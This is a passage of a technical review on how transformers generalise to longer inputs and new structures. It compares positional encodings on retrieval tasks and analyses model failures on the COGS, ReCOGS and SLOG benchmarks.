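More training on the same lengths would not help. Singh and colleagues tried three amounts of weight decay, and accuracy at new lengths stayed between 0.08 and 0.10. The heads kept attending to some index from the training range. With the strongest decay, this index averaged 12.7, close to 13, the answer's position in a 16-token training sequence.

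Accuracy also stayed at chance after repairs to the trained table of position vectors. One repair gave every new index the last trained vector, so the head could not tell the new positions apart. Another scaled the new indices down to fit the trained range. With 48 tokens, this puts neighbours about a third of an index apart, so "two places back" no longer matches any spacing the head learned.

The same thing happened in a larger model with two layers and four heads, which had to output the symbol three places back at every position. With a learned absolute encoding, it scored 0.66 at 24 tokens, 0.51 at 32 and 0.37 at 48. These scores are close to the share of trained positions at each length, which is 16/24, 16/32 and 16/48. The model was accurate at trained positions but dropped abruptly to chance at index 16, so its average score fell gradually as longer inputs added more untrained positions.

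The untrained vectors guarantee this failure before training starts, so we can learn little from it about what the model learned on the indices it did have. One model might have arranged its sixteen vectors in a regular pattern, with every position related to the position two back in the same way. Another might have memorised nine separate links, one for each training length (index 7 to index 5, 8 to 6, and so on up to 15 to 13). Both would score near chance at length 20. The test does show that neither model computes the rule at every length, which matters to anyone who wants to use such a model on longer inputs.

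Leaving out a length in the middle would better distinguish the regular pattern from memorised links. If training included lengths 8 to 16 except 12, every index would still get a trained vector, but no example would link index 11 to index 9. Only the regular pattern would then give the right answer at length 12.

Chen, Liang and Lin (2025) give a more general account in *On the Limitations and Capabilities of Position Embeddings for Length Generalization*. They start from a simplified attention layer whose scores depend only on position, so a table with one entry for each pair of positions describes it completely. They then count the distinct non-zero values the table must contain. Copying the token *K* places back requires only one such value at any length, because the table has the same value along one diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

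When this count does not grow with length, Chen and colleagues prove that some position encoding allows the layer to generalise by making all entries with the same role share a parameter. Relative encoding does this for the copying task because it has one parameter for each distance. Absolute encoding has a separate parameter for each pair of positions, so the parameters for new pairs are untrained. When the count does grow, no encoding helps except in a negligible set of cases. For full transformers, they only conjecture the corresponding claim, with support from experiments. In their view, an encoding determines where the model applies the operations it learned in training but cannot add new ones.

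### Why a rotary encoding carries over

A rotary encoding has no table that could run out of trained rows. If *R*ₙ stands for the rotation it applies at index *n*, and *W*_Q and *W*_K for the learned matrices that produce the two vectors being compared, the score is proportional to

(*R*ₙ*W*_Q*x*ₙ)ᵀ(*R*ₜ*W*_K*x*ₜ) = *x*ₙᵀ*W*_Qᵀ*R*ₜ₋ₙ*W*_K*x*ₜ.

The two sides are equal because rotating back by *n* and forward by *t* is the same as rotating once by *t* − *n*. Tokens at indices 12 and 10 therefore get the same score as identical tokens at 46 and 44. A preference for the token two places back, learned on short sequences, holds at any length. In the experiments, average attention peaked exactly *K* places back in every run at every length.

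The equation does not guarantee correct retrieval, though. A sequence of 48 tokens contains distances of 16 to 47, which never occurred in training. The right distance keeps its score, but one of these new distances could in principle score higher.

Singh and colleagues explain why this did not happen. Write *δ* for *t* − *n*, so that the answer is at *δ* = −*K*. If the vectors for the last token and for the other tokens share a suitably aligned component, the average score at *δ* is

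*ρ*² Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos((*δ* + *K*)*θ*ᵢ),

where *ρ* is the size of the shared component, the *θ*ᵢ are the angles by which the encoding rotates per place, and the *w*ᵢ are positive weights that add up to 1. At *δ* = −*K* every cosine equals 1, so no other distance can score higher, including distances that training never covered. In the trained models, the shared component made up 80 to 86% of the squared size of these vectors for *K* = 2 and 3. The researchers leave open why training arrives at this arrangement.

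Training a model with rotary encoding does not guarantee that it will work on longer inputs. A control with *K* = 2 kept the rotary encoding but used the raw attention scores as weights, without the softmax that normally makes the weights positive and sum to 1. It scored 0.96 at 16 tokens and 0.07 at 48, even though its attention scores still depended on position only through distance. Training had constrained those scores only at the distances it contained, and at new distances they could take almost any value. An untrained distance can therefore do as much damage as an untrained index.

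### Attention shared among more tokens

Even when the right token has the highest score, it loses some attention as the sequence grows. The softmax gives each token a weight equal to the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. If *φ*(*δ*) is the average score at *δ*, the weight on the right token is

*a*(*L*) = e^*φ*(−*K*) / Σ_*δ* e^*φ*(*δ*) = 1 / (1 + (*L* − 1)*r*).

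The second form comes from dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(*φ*(−*K*)). Here *r* is the average of e^(*φ*(*δ*) − *φ*(−*K*)) over the other *L* − 1 tokens. Each extra token adds a positive term to the denominator, so the weight falls. If distant tokens all have similarly low scores, *r* stays roughly constant and 1/*a* rises linearly with length.

The measurements fit such lines fairly well. For *K* = 1 the fitted line is 1/*a* = 0.82 + 0.022(*L* − 1), which gives a weight of 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.54 at 48. For *K* = 2 the line is flatter, and the weight falls only from 0.86 to 0.73 over the same range. Accuracy at 48 tokens was 0.83 for *K* = 1 and still 1.00 for *K* = 2, so a head can lose a good deal of weight before it outputs a wrong symbol.

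Model size also matters. With vectors of 16 numbers instead of 64, the rotary model's score for *K* = 2 fell from 1.00 at 16 tokens to 0.41 at 48. Narrower vectors allow fewer rotation angles, so the right distance stands out less from the others.

The rotary and absolute models therefore fail differently. For *K* = 1, the rotary head still attends most to the right place at 48 tokens but gives too much weight to the rest, while the absolute head attends to the wrong place. We can distinguish these failures from the attention weights, but not from accuracy at a single length.

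### Separating length from position index

Researchers can separate length from position index by varying each one independently:

| | Every index occurred in training | Some indices are new |
|---|---|---|
| **Training length** | The in-distribution test | A 12-token sequence numbered from 30 |
| **Greater length** | A 48-token sequence, after training that covered indices 0 to 47 | The usual length split |

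By the arguments above, a rotary model gives the same answer as before when a 12-token sequence is numbered from 30, because the distances between tokens haven't changed. A model with a learned absolute encoding has only untrained position vectors for these indices, so it should do no better than chance.

Testing greater length alone is harder, because training has to cover the high indices without using long sequences. One method is to add the same random number to all the indices of a training sequence, as Veitsman and colleagues did in the reversal experiment described earlier. This trains every index but keeps the distances between indices short. Another is to spread a short sequence over a wide range of indices, which also covers long distances.

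Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used the second method in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. For each training batch they chose a length of up to 40, drew that many different indices between 1 and 2,048, and assigned them to the tokens in ascending order. Five tokens might get the indices 12, 310, 774, 1,203 and 1,990. They tested on lengths 41 to 500, with indices drawn in the same way. The model received the correct number of blank places for its output, so it did not have to decide when to stop.

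They trained about 6,000 models on 15 tasks and report that random indices raised accuracy at unseen lengths by 12.0 percentage points on average. This average compares the best randomised encoding on each task with the best ordinary one, and each score is the best of 30 runs. The effect varied greatly between tasks and encodings:

| Task | Chance | Learned absolute: ordinary → random indices | Relative: ordinary → random indices |
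|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 20% | 25.9 → 99.5 | 91.9 → 100.0 |
| Reversing a string | 50% | 50.7 → 52.9 | 58.3 → 95.1 |
| Duplicating a string | 50% | 50.8 → 53.0 | 51.7 → 75.1 |
| Adding binary numbers | 50% | 49.8 → 61.7 | 54.3 → 64.5 |
| Parity (odd or even number of 1s) | 50% | 50.3 → 52.6 | 51.8 → 52.2 |

On sorting, untrained indices seem to have caused almost all of the learned encoding's trouble. But on nine of the fifteen tasks, the learned encoding stayed within three points of chance even though training had covered every index, so something else must have gone wrong. These averages include only unseen lengths, so they don't show whether each model had mastered its task at the training lengths. Ruoss and colleagues mention less peaked attention on longer inputs as a separate cause.

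Random indices also change the task. Neighbouring tokens are about 50 indices apart in a sequence of 40 tokens but only about 4 apart in one of 500, so the test still has an unfamiliar pattern of indices. "Two places back" also no longer corresponds to a fixed difference between indices, so a rotary head cannot use the solution that worked in the retrieval task. A failure with random indices may therefore come from the harder task rather than from length.

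Shifting all position indices by the same amount keeps neighbouring symbols next to each other. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) applied this shift to two tasks in which a model tracks a state as it reads, either the parity of a string of bits or the open brackets in a nested sequence. The paper trained transformers on strings of 40 symbols, added a random number from 0 to 400 to the indices in each batch, and tested on 8 to 128 symbols. The shift greatly improved the transformers' accuracy at new lengths but did not make it perfect, while an LSTM was perfect throughout. Unseen indices were therefore a major cause of the transformers' failure on these tasks, but not the only one.

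For parity, the researchers suggest that the transformer counts the 1s and then checks whether the count is odd. About half the bits are 1s, so a training string contains about 20 of them and never more than 40, while a string of 128 bits contains about 64. A model that has learned to tell odd from even only for the counts in its training data will then fail on the longer strings, however well it handles the indices.

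A test with no new lengths or indices supports this explanation. The researchers kept the strings at 40 bits but changed the proportion of 1s, and accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half. The LSTM again made no mistakes. The training data had not covered a quantity that the model probably computes on the way to its answer. The design therefore needs to control for such quantities too, because length itself may not be what lowers accuracy on longer inputs.

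Researchers can also keep new indices out of the questions instead of training the model on them. Some tasks in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) ask the model about a numbered place in the input, always between 0 and 19. Longer test inputs only add places that are never asked about. Failures on these inputs cannot come from an unfamiliar number in the question, although the extra tokens still compete for attention.

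### Testing on shorter inputs

If accuracy also falls on inputs shorter than those in training, that drop cannot be caused by new position indices, new distances or attention spread over more tokens, because shorter inputs have none of these.

Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, ran this test on a retrieval task in which the distance varies. The input is a string of *n* bits and a number *i*, and the output is the *i*th bit. They trained each model at a single length, kept the runs that reached perfect accuracy on new examples of that length, and tested them at half and double the length. The models included transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, a newer kind of network that, like recurrent networks, carries a running state. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

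| Training length | Accuracy at half the length | Accuracy at double the length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.629 | 0.535 |
| 16 | 0.554 | 0.520 |
| 32 | 0.527 | 0.510 |
| 64 | 0.514 | 0.500 |

These models did nearly as badly at half the training length as at double it, so unseen positions alone can't explain the failures. The models had learned something tied to one particular length.

The models could still retrieve bits from the first half of the string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues note that any short problem becomes a longer one if we append bits that are never queried. A 32-bit problem with 32 extra bits is an ordinary example for a model trained on 64-bit strings, and these models answered such examples perfectly. The drop must therefore come from the change in the input's layout. For example, when the number *i* comes last, a half-length input puts it in a position that always held a bit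 during training.

The position encoding may make this worse. It encodes each position as a fraction of the training length, and the number *i* as (*i* − 1)/*n*. If the test length were used for *n* in that second fraction, the question would point to the wrong position. Kozachinskiy and colleagues did not expect good results at other lengths with this encoding. Their test is a reason for caution about training at a single length, but it is less informative about models trained on a range of lengths, like those in the fixed-distance task.

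### Which encoding generalises best

The fixed-distance experiments favour rotary encoding, but Kazemnejad and colleagues got their best results without any positional encoding and poor ones with rotary encoding. They averaged their ranking over ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and SCAN, using models of about 107 million parameters and three seeds for each combination of task and encoding. ALiBi came in the middle, behind T5's scheme, and rotary encoding did only slightly better than absolute encoding.

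Part of the disagreement arises because the two studies define absolute encoding differently. Kazemnejad and colleagues used the sine and cosine version, so their absolute models avoided the failure that Singh and colleagues analyse. The models of Ruoss and colleagues attended in both directions, so without an encoding they had no access to word order. Their poor results without one, such as 52.8% on reversing strings, therefore do not contradict the ranking.

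With ALiBi, whose penalty favours the nearest tokens, the one-layer retrieval model scored about 0.97 for *K* = 1 but only 0.11 to 0.13 for *K* = 2, because the head attended to the token one place back instead of two. A deeper model could presumably copy one place back twice, which may be why ALiBi did better in the larger models. T5's scheme can pick out any distance, but its retrieval accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 on longer sequences, because distant tokens all share the same learned number and together draw attention away from the target.

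Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with more than a billion parameters on computer code, in passages of 1,024 tokens. Beyond that length, the rotary model's predictions became drastically worse, while ALiBi and the model without a position encoding held up to almost twice the length. Badly chosen attention scores at new distances might explain the rotary model's sudden failure, which the slow loss of attention weight in the retrieval task does not obviously explain.

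*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) shows that generalisation depends on the task, by comparing 25 combinations of encoding and task in one-layer, single-head models. Each model was tested at three times its training length, and only four combinations generalised. Rotary encoding scored at least 0.87 when the model had to attend to the previous token or the one three places back. It never scored above 0.16 on copying and reversing, where the distance to the right token grows with the input. The sine and cosine encoding scored between 0.83 and 0.92 when the task was to attend to the first token, and the learned absolute encoding scored 1.00. The first token has the same index at every length, so training had covered that index.

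## COGS: deeper nesting and variable numbers never seen in training

The nesting tests in COGS change almost everything at once, whereas a longer input in the retrieval task brought little besides new position indices. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) asked models to translate English sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that record who did what to whom. The training set has 24,155 examples and the generalisation set has 21,000, a thousand for each of 21 kinds of novelty. Eighteen of these only put known words into known structures. Two test deeper nesting than the training set contains, and the last moves a phrase to a new grammatical position, which the next section covers.

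COGS has two depth tests, one with nested clauses, as in "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted", and one with nested prepositional phrases, as in "the ball in the bottle in the box". Training sentences have depths 0 to 2, and test sentences have depths 3 to 12.

Kim and Linzen trained small transformers and LSTMs, which got 96–99% of new in-distribution examples right. The transformers scored 0% on the deeper sentences, and the best LSTM got 3% right at depths 3 to 5 and none beyond that. Yao and Koller collected later results in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022). Most models that write the formula token by token still scored 0% on nested clauses, including the improved transformers of Csordás and colleagues. Two parsers that first build a tree scored 100% on nested clauses and 99% on nested phrases. One token-by-token model also reached 100%,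 but its developers had added deeper sentences to its training data, and Yao and Koller report that it fails on sentences deeper than those added.

### One sentence and its formula

COGS numbers the words of a sentence from 0, so "Emma found the cup on the tray in the room" has "found" at place 1, "cup" at 3, "tray" at 6 and "room" at 9. Its formula is:

`*cup(x_3); *tray(x_6); *room(x_9); find.agent(x_1, Emma) AND find.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cup.nmod.on(x_3, x_6) AND tray.nmod.in(x_6, x_9)`

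The variable x₁ stands for the finding event, and x₃ for the cup Emma finds. The asterisk corresponds to "the", and "nmod" links a noun to the noun that modifies it. Each variable's index is the position of its word in the sentence. Kim and Linzen chose this scheme so that the models would not have to pick arbitrary names for more and more entities.

Adding "in the house" makes the sentence three words longer. It also adds `*house(x_12);` and `AND room.nmod.in(x_9, x_12)` to the formula, which come to 23 tokens because COGS treats every bracket, underscore and full stop as a separate token. In this sentence pattern, the last noun is `x_9` at depth 2 and `x_39` at depth 12, and the formula at depth 12 is 230 tokens longer.

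Deeper nesting also makes the input and output longer, so the model has to stop later. The longest training output has 153 tokens, and the longest test output has 480. The extra tokens occupy position indices that training never reached, and the formula contains variable indices that the model may never have produced. An unseen variable index causes the same kind of problem as an unseen position, because the model's vector for a token such as "39" is untrained.

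### How the outputs go wrong

Kim and Linzen considered whether the new variable numbers alone could explain the failures, and their error counts suggest not. The numbers were the only mistake in just 0.5% of the wrong outputs, while the model stopped too early in 90.3%. But these counts don't rule out the numbers as a contributing cause, because a model that stops after 100 tokens never reaches the part of the formula where most of the high numbers would appear.

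The counts are also weak evidence about nesting, because the transformers already struggled with long outputs in distribution. On test examples with more than 95 output tokens, the transformers got 13% right and the LSTMs got 68%. The few correct answers on the depth tests were all at depth 3 and had at most 120 tokens, well within the output lengths seen in training.

Yao and Koller kept the COGS sentences but removed the variables by having models output one part-of-speech tag per word, such as "Det N V" for "the baby screamed". T5 scored 4% on both nesting tests, and BART, another pretrained model, scored 6% on clauses and 19% on phrases. A look-up table that gives each word its most frequent tag scored 98% and 100% on the same tests.

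Yao and Koller take these results to show a general weakness with unfamiliar structures, noting that the same models fail on the subject-modifier test, where training and test sentences have the same length. For the nesting tests, though, the tagging results suggest that length is the problem. A model can tag every word correctly, as the look-up table does, without working out which clause belongs to which verb, so misunderstanding the nesting is unlikely to explain a score of 4%. Yao and Koller also found that the main error on these tests was output that was too short or too shallow.

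### Adding length without depth

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, trained models on the missing lengths without showing them any deeper nesting. They joined existing training sentences and their formulas end to end, then renumbered the variables to match. For example, the cat in "a cat rolled Lina" is x₁, but it becomes x₅ when the sentence follows "Mia ate a cake", counting only words. None of the joined examples goes beyond depth 2, because joining sentences does not put one inside another. No original training output has more than 153 tokens, so a joined example has to combine at least four of the originals to match the longest test output.

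Wu and colleagues added 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,072 such examples and trained small transformers and LSTMs, with 20 seeds for each setting. Without the additions, the transformers scored 0.4% on clauses and 8.4% on phrases, and the LSTMs scored 0.2% and 4.1%. Both kinds of model improved greatly with the added examples. Wu and colleagues plot the new accuracies without listing them, but describe them as far above the best published results. In their survey of earlier token-by-token models, the best scores were 25% on clauses and 35% on phrases.

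They conclude that the failure on nested clauses came largely from a lack of long training sequences, and that the models are otherwise "very capable at handling novel recursion depths". The argument is that nothing in the additions shows how to interpret a clause three levels down, so a model that interprets one correctly after this training must have learned how from sentences of depth 0 to 2. The additions only trained the vectors for high positions and high numbers, and gave examples of stopping late.

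The added data change the question. The original question was whether a model trained on COGS as it stands can handle deeper sentences, and the answer is still no. But researchers had read the zero scores as evidence about nesting, and a test that supplies the missing lengths gives better evidence about that.

The additions probably didn't help merely by making the training data larger or more varied, which might improve any model. In other experiments, Wu and colleagues altered up to 15% of the suitable training examples to help with the subject-modifier test, for instance by inserting filler words or new kinds of phrase, but added no long sequences. The transformer never scored above 4.2% on clauses or 10.2% on phrases.

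A harder problem is that joined sentences resemble nested ones. In "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted", the clauses follow one another much as separate sentences would. Training on joined sentences gives a model practice at processing one clause after another, and the ordinary training data already contain examples of "said that" linking a verb to the next clause. The control may therefore teach part of what the depth test requires, though it contains no complete example of it.

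The control also adds high position indices, high variable indices, long outputs and late stops all at once, so it separates them from depth but not from each other. The T5 results help somewhat, because T5 uses relative position encoding and so has no untrained vectors for high position indices. After training on the unchanged COGS data, it still scored 0 on nested clauses. Wu and colleagues write that it scored 0.0% on both nesting tests, but their table, which takes the result from Yao and Koller, lists 9% for phrases. Either way, models can fail on nested clauses without untrained absolute positions, and the tagging results show that they can also fail without variable indices.

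### Random variable numbers

Wu and colleagues went on to build a revised benchmark, ReCOGS, in which variable numbers have nothing to do with word positions. They replaced every number with a random one, using the same number wherever the formula refers to the same entity. With one possible choice of random numbers, the two formats for "a dog wanted to sleep" are:

| Benchmark | Formula |
|---|---|
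| COGS | `dog(x_1) AND want.agent(x_2, x_1) AND want.xcomp(x_2, x_4) AND sleep.agent(x_4, x_1)` |
| ReCOGS | `dog(31); want(8) AND agent(8, 31) AND xcomp(8, 52) AND sleep(52) AND agent(52, 31)` |

They made five versions of each training example with different random numbers and included 15,360 joined examples, for a total of 135,547. They also removed some redundant symbols, and a later section covers the effect of this change.

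A model has no way to predict that the dog's number is 31, so Wu and colleagues score outputs with semantic exact match instead of ordinary exact match. An output is correct if some one-to-one renaming of its variables turns it into the reference formula, with the parts joined by AND in any order. Everything else must match exactly. Writing 5 wherever the reference has 31 is fine, but writing `dog(5)` and later `agent(52, 6)` is wrong, because 5 and 6 would both have to become 31.

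The numbers can change freely because they carry no meaning. "There is an *x* that is a cat and runs" makes the same claim with *y* in place of *x*. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) goes further, using an automated theorem prover to check whether two formulas are logically equivalent even when variables are renamed or parts are reordered.

To measure the effect of random numbering, Wu and colleagues also made a version of ReCOGS that keeps the position-based numbers. Both kinds of model scored significantly higher on it. Position-based numbering had put unseen numbers into the deeper formulas, but it had also made the task easier in another way. When a COGS formula mentions the dog again, the model can take the number from the word's place in the sentence. With random numbers, it has to find the number it gave the dog earlier in its output. Wu and colleagues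 consider this tracking a real part of interpreting a sentence, and think COGS had partly hidden how hard it is for these models. Random numbers also make training noisier, because the model can't predict which number a variable will get at its first mention, and this could account for some of the lower scores with random numbering.

Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, gives exact figures for the version with position-based numbers. Over 20 runs, Wu and colleagues' small transformer averaged 52.4% on nested clauses and 40.2% on nested phrases, far above its 0.4% and 8.4% on COGS. The joined examples can't explain the whole gain, because this version also has shorter formulas and more lenient scoring. The models still got about half of the deeper sentences wrong, so "very capable" looks too strong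 for this version. The small differences between runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.1 points, would fit a fixed limit, such as a depth or length beyond which every run fails, but averages alone cannot confirm one.

### A missing depth inside the training range

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023), an extension of COGS whose authors include Kim and Linzen, separated depth from length without joining any sentences. The training set contains depths 0 to 2 and 4, and the test set covers depths 3 and 5 to 12. Depth 3 is therefore new at test time, but its sentences are generally no longer than the depth-4 sentences in the training set. The scoring ignores variable names and the order of the parts.

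SLOG also adds centre embedding, in which a clause sits in the middle of another, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". The reader has to remember "the cat" until its verb, "held", which comes after the inner clause. In the older tests, each new phrase or clause comes at the end.

Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, reprints the scores of Li and colleagues' models, which are averages over five seeds, in per cent:

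| Nesting | Depth at test | Transformer trained from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 3 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 98.9 |
| Prepositional phrases | 5–12 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| Clauses at the end | 3 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 98.1 |
| Clauses at the end | 5–12 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| Centre embedding | 3 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 50.7 |
| Centre embedding | 5–12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With prepositional phrases, all three models handled the missing depth almost perfectly but failed on most sentences beyond depth 4. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' conclusion, since a new depth alone did little harm. But the missing depth is an easier test, because a model trained on depths 2 and 4 may handle depth 3 without being able to handle depth 5.

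Excessive length is not a plausible explanation for the failure on centre embedding. The transformer trained from scratch got nothing right at depth 3, even though its training data included centre embedding at depth 4. Those examples may have been too few to learn from. Wu and colleagues' conclusion about hidden ability therefore applies at most to nesting at the end of a sentence, the only kind in COGS.

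Wei's own system scored 100% on all six rows. It gives each word a grammatical type, then repeatedly updates every position with one learned rule that uses only that position and its two neighbours. A fixed program turns the final types into a formula, so the model doesn't have to write variable numbers or choose where to stop. The model also learned from the steps of correct parses, which gave it more information about structure than the other models had.

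In a second 2026 paper, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, Wei kept the word types but combined them with fixed parsing rules. On nested clauses, this system averaged 18.8% at depth 3 and 17.7% at depths 5 to 12, with standard deviations of about 34 points over ten seeds. Such a wide spread around a low average means that a few runs did well and most got almost nothing right. The near-identical averages suggest that runs that could parse depth 3 could usually parse the deeper sentences too, so accuracy seems to have depended on the seed and hardly at all on length.

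### Handling depth without recursion

A program can pass the COGS nesting tests without using recursion. Bruns wrote one for the position-numbered version of ReCOGS in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The program matches a sentence against 19 flat patterns, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb and another noun phrase, and has extra rules for skipping over prepositional phrases and clause openings. It never builds a phrase out of smaller phrases. It got all 1,000 sentences right on each of the two nesting tests, up to depth 12.

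The program can do this because each new phrase or clause comes at the end. It writes the formula one token at a time, so the same loop that handles the second phrase can handle the twelfth. Because Bruns wrote the rules by hand, the program proves that a transformer could carry out this procedure but not that it would learn to do so in training. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) describes a trained model that also reaches high accuracy on both COGS nesting tests without using trees, but the model is not an ordinary transformer.

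Depth can matter more when the model cannot work step by step. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) trained GPT-2 models to judge whether expressions built from AND, OR and NOT are true. Training expressions had at most five operations, and the test varied the number of operations and the nesting depth separately. Accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth among expressions of the same length, while its correlation with length among expressions of the same depth was only −0.21.

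These models output a single true-or-false answer, so they did not have to write a long output or decide where to stop. They also could not write down the value of an inner expression before using it in an outer one, whereas a COGS model can write the part of the formula for each level in turn. He attributes the failures to the fixed number of layers, assuming that each layer can resolve one level of nesting. If so, eight-layer models should have handled deeper expressions than four-layer ones, but their accuracies differed by no more than one percentage point at any depth up to 10.

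## COGS: phrases in grammatical positions that training left out

The remaining structural test in COGS puts prepositional phrases in a new grammatical position without adding length or depth. They modify only objects in training, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table", but modify subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". Wu and colleagues list nine earlier models that generate the formula token by token, including pretrained versions of T5 and BART, and all nine scored 0 on this test. The same models scored between 53% and 99% on the COGS tests that only put known words into known structures.

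The phrase's grammatical role is not the only thing that changes:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Emma broke the bottle on the table | `*bottle(x_3); *table(x_6); break.agent(x_1, Emma) AND break.theme(x_1, x_3) AND bottle.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)` |
| The bottle on the table broke | `*bottle(x_1); *table(x_4); bottle.nmod.on(x_1, x_4) AND break.theme(x_5, x_1)` |

In training, a modified noun never has a number below 3, because a subject, a verb and an article always come before it. In the test sentence, its number is 1. The term `bottle.nmod.on`, which links the two nouns, comes before the verb's term instead of after it. "Table" comes between the subject and its verb, where no noun appears in training.

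Wu and colleagues suspected that the numbering caused much of the failure. They also objected that the training data fit a grammar that bans prepositional phrases in subjects just as well as they fit English.

### Changing the numbers and the word order

Models trained on the original data made errors consistent with the numbering explanation. They never put the modifier term first, where the correct formula has it, and they always gave the modified noun a number that such nouns had in training.

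Wu and colleagues then changed the training data in three ways, without adding any prepositional phrases to subjects:

- They moved the object to the front in 5% of the examples with a prepositional phrase, which turns "Emma ate the cake on the table" into "The cake on the table Emma ate".
- They also sprinkled one to three "um"s into 5% of such examples, which shifts the numbers of the words that follow.
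- In a separate experiment, they added participial phrases to both subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". The formulas mark these phrases with a new label, `acl`, where prepositional phrases have `nmod`. An easier version uses `nmod` for both.

The table gives average accuracy on the subject test over 20 seeds, in per cent.

| Training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
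| Original COGS | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Objects moved to the front | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Objects moved and "um" added | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Participial phrases, own label | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| Participial phrases, shared label | 88.7 | 82.7 |

Moving objects to the front gives modified nouns low numbers and puts the modifier term first, so these details contributed to the zero scores. But about four fifths of the transformer's answers were still wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that the numbering was the main cause. That conclusion depends on the participial results, but participial phrases change more than the numbers.

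Moisio and colleagues tested whether the numbering was the obstacle by adding participial phrases to subjects only. These phrases supply the low numbers and the early modifier terms, so if numbering were the obstacle, the subject-only data should have worked as well as the original mixture, in which the phrases modified both subjects and objects. With separate labels, the transformer scored 32.0% with the mixture but 0.2% with the subject-only data. With the shared label, it scored 83.8% and 81.8%, respectively. The shared label gives "painting" the same kind of meaning as "on" or "beside", so the training data in effect contain a new preposition that occurs in subjects.

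Other experiments also suggest that the numbering is only part of the problem. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese, a task with no variable numbers. Prepositional phrases again modified only direct objects in training. The models translated 99.9% of new in-distribution sentences correctly and 0.0% of those with modified subjects. The word positions were still unfamiliar, however, because no training sentence had such a phrase near its beginning.

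ReCOGS, the revised benchmark with random variable numbers, also includes the moved objects and the "um"s. On its subject test, transformers averaged 4.5% and LSTMs 13.4%. The random numbers make entities harder to track, which may partly explain these low scores.

### Which noun belongs to the verb

SLOG, which extends COGS with more structural tests, adds 100 standalone noun phrases containing prepositional phrases, such as "the cat on the table", to its 32,755 training examples. Li and colleagues included them so that modified nouns would also occur with low numbers. The transformer trained from scratch still scored 0.0% on modified subjects, even though the scoring ignores variable names and the order of terms. A hundred examples may be too few to help much.

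SLOG also tests modified indirect objects, which never occur in training either. Li and colleagues broke the results down by construction (accuracy in per cent):

| Position of the modified phrase | Example | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object of a passive | A fish was given to a cat on the mat | 95.5 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| Indirect object after the direct object | Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat | 22.9 | 50.5 | 75.5 |
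| Indirect object before the direct object | Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish | 4.5 | 9.7 | 36.3 |
| Subject | A cat on a mat ate a fish | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.9 |

A new grammatical role alone did not cause failure, since even the transformer trained from scratch handled the passives almost perfectly. Li and colleagues found that many errors fit a rule that attaches a prepositional phrase to the noun phrase right after the verb. This rule is right for the passives, but in "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat" it wrongly attaches "on the mat" to "a fish". In the last two constructions, the prepositional phrase also separates the verb from one of its arguments, and the models tended to use the nearer noun as that argument. For "A cat on the mat froze", their output often had the mat freezing instead of the cat.

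Bruns's hand-written program would make the same mistake without its extra rule for skipping nouns that follow a preposition. With that rule, it got 92.2% of the subject test right on the position-numbered version of ReCOGS. Trained transformers averaged 19.7%, well short of what a transformer can represent. Bruns predicted 96% of one class of the trained models' errors by working out what the program would do without the rule.

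Kumon and Yanaka searched their trained transformers for a subset of the weights that would do well on modified subjects with the rest switched off. The subsets they found scored 57.0% on translation and 12.4% on writing logical formulas, where the full models scored 0.0% and 0.1%. Erasing the information about which phrases modify direct objects raised these scores considerably, especially for formulas. This suggests that the models had associated prepositional phrases too closely with the one position they had in training. But the search used examples with modified subjects to choose the weights, so the models did not reach 57.0% from the original training data alone.

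### A ban on modified subjects

A learner could reasonably conclude from the COGS training data that prepositional phrases can appear only in objects. Languages have restrictions of this kind. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", although "sleepy" can go in both places.

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that the subject test is unfair for this reason. They compare it with a COGS test on proper names, which they consider fair. In that test, "Paula" occurs in training only as a single word with its formula, and the model must then interpret sentences with Paula as subject or object. Other names occur in both roles in training, so the model only has to recognise Paula as a name. By contrast, no subject in training contains a prepositional phrase. Their small transformer scored 0.98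 on the names and 0.00 on modified subjects, and with ReCOGS it scored 0.92 and 0.01.

They then tried to make the name test fail in the same way. When they gave Paula a formula shaped like a verb's, accuracy with Paula as subject fell from 0.92 to 0.03, presumably because the model no longer treated Paula as a name. When they restored the formula but removed every name from subject position in training, accuracy fell to 0.22. When they instead removed names from object position, accuracy was 0.85, so the loss of training data cannot explain the fall to 0.22.

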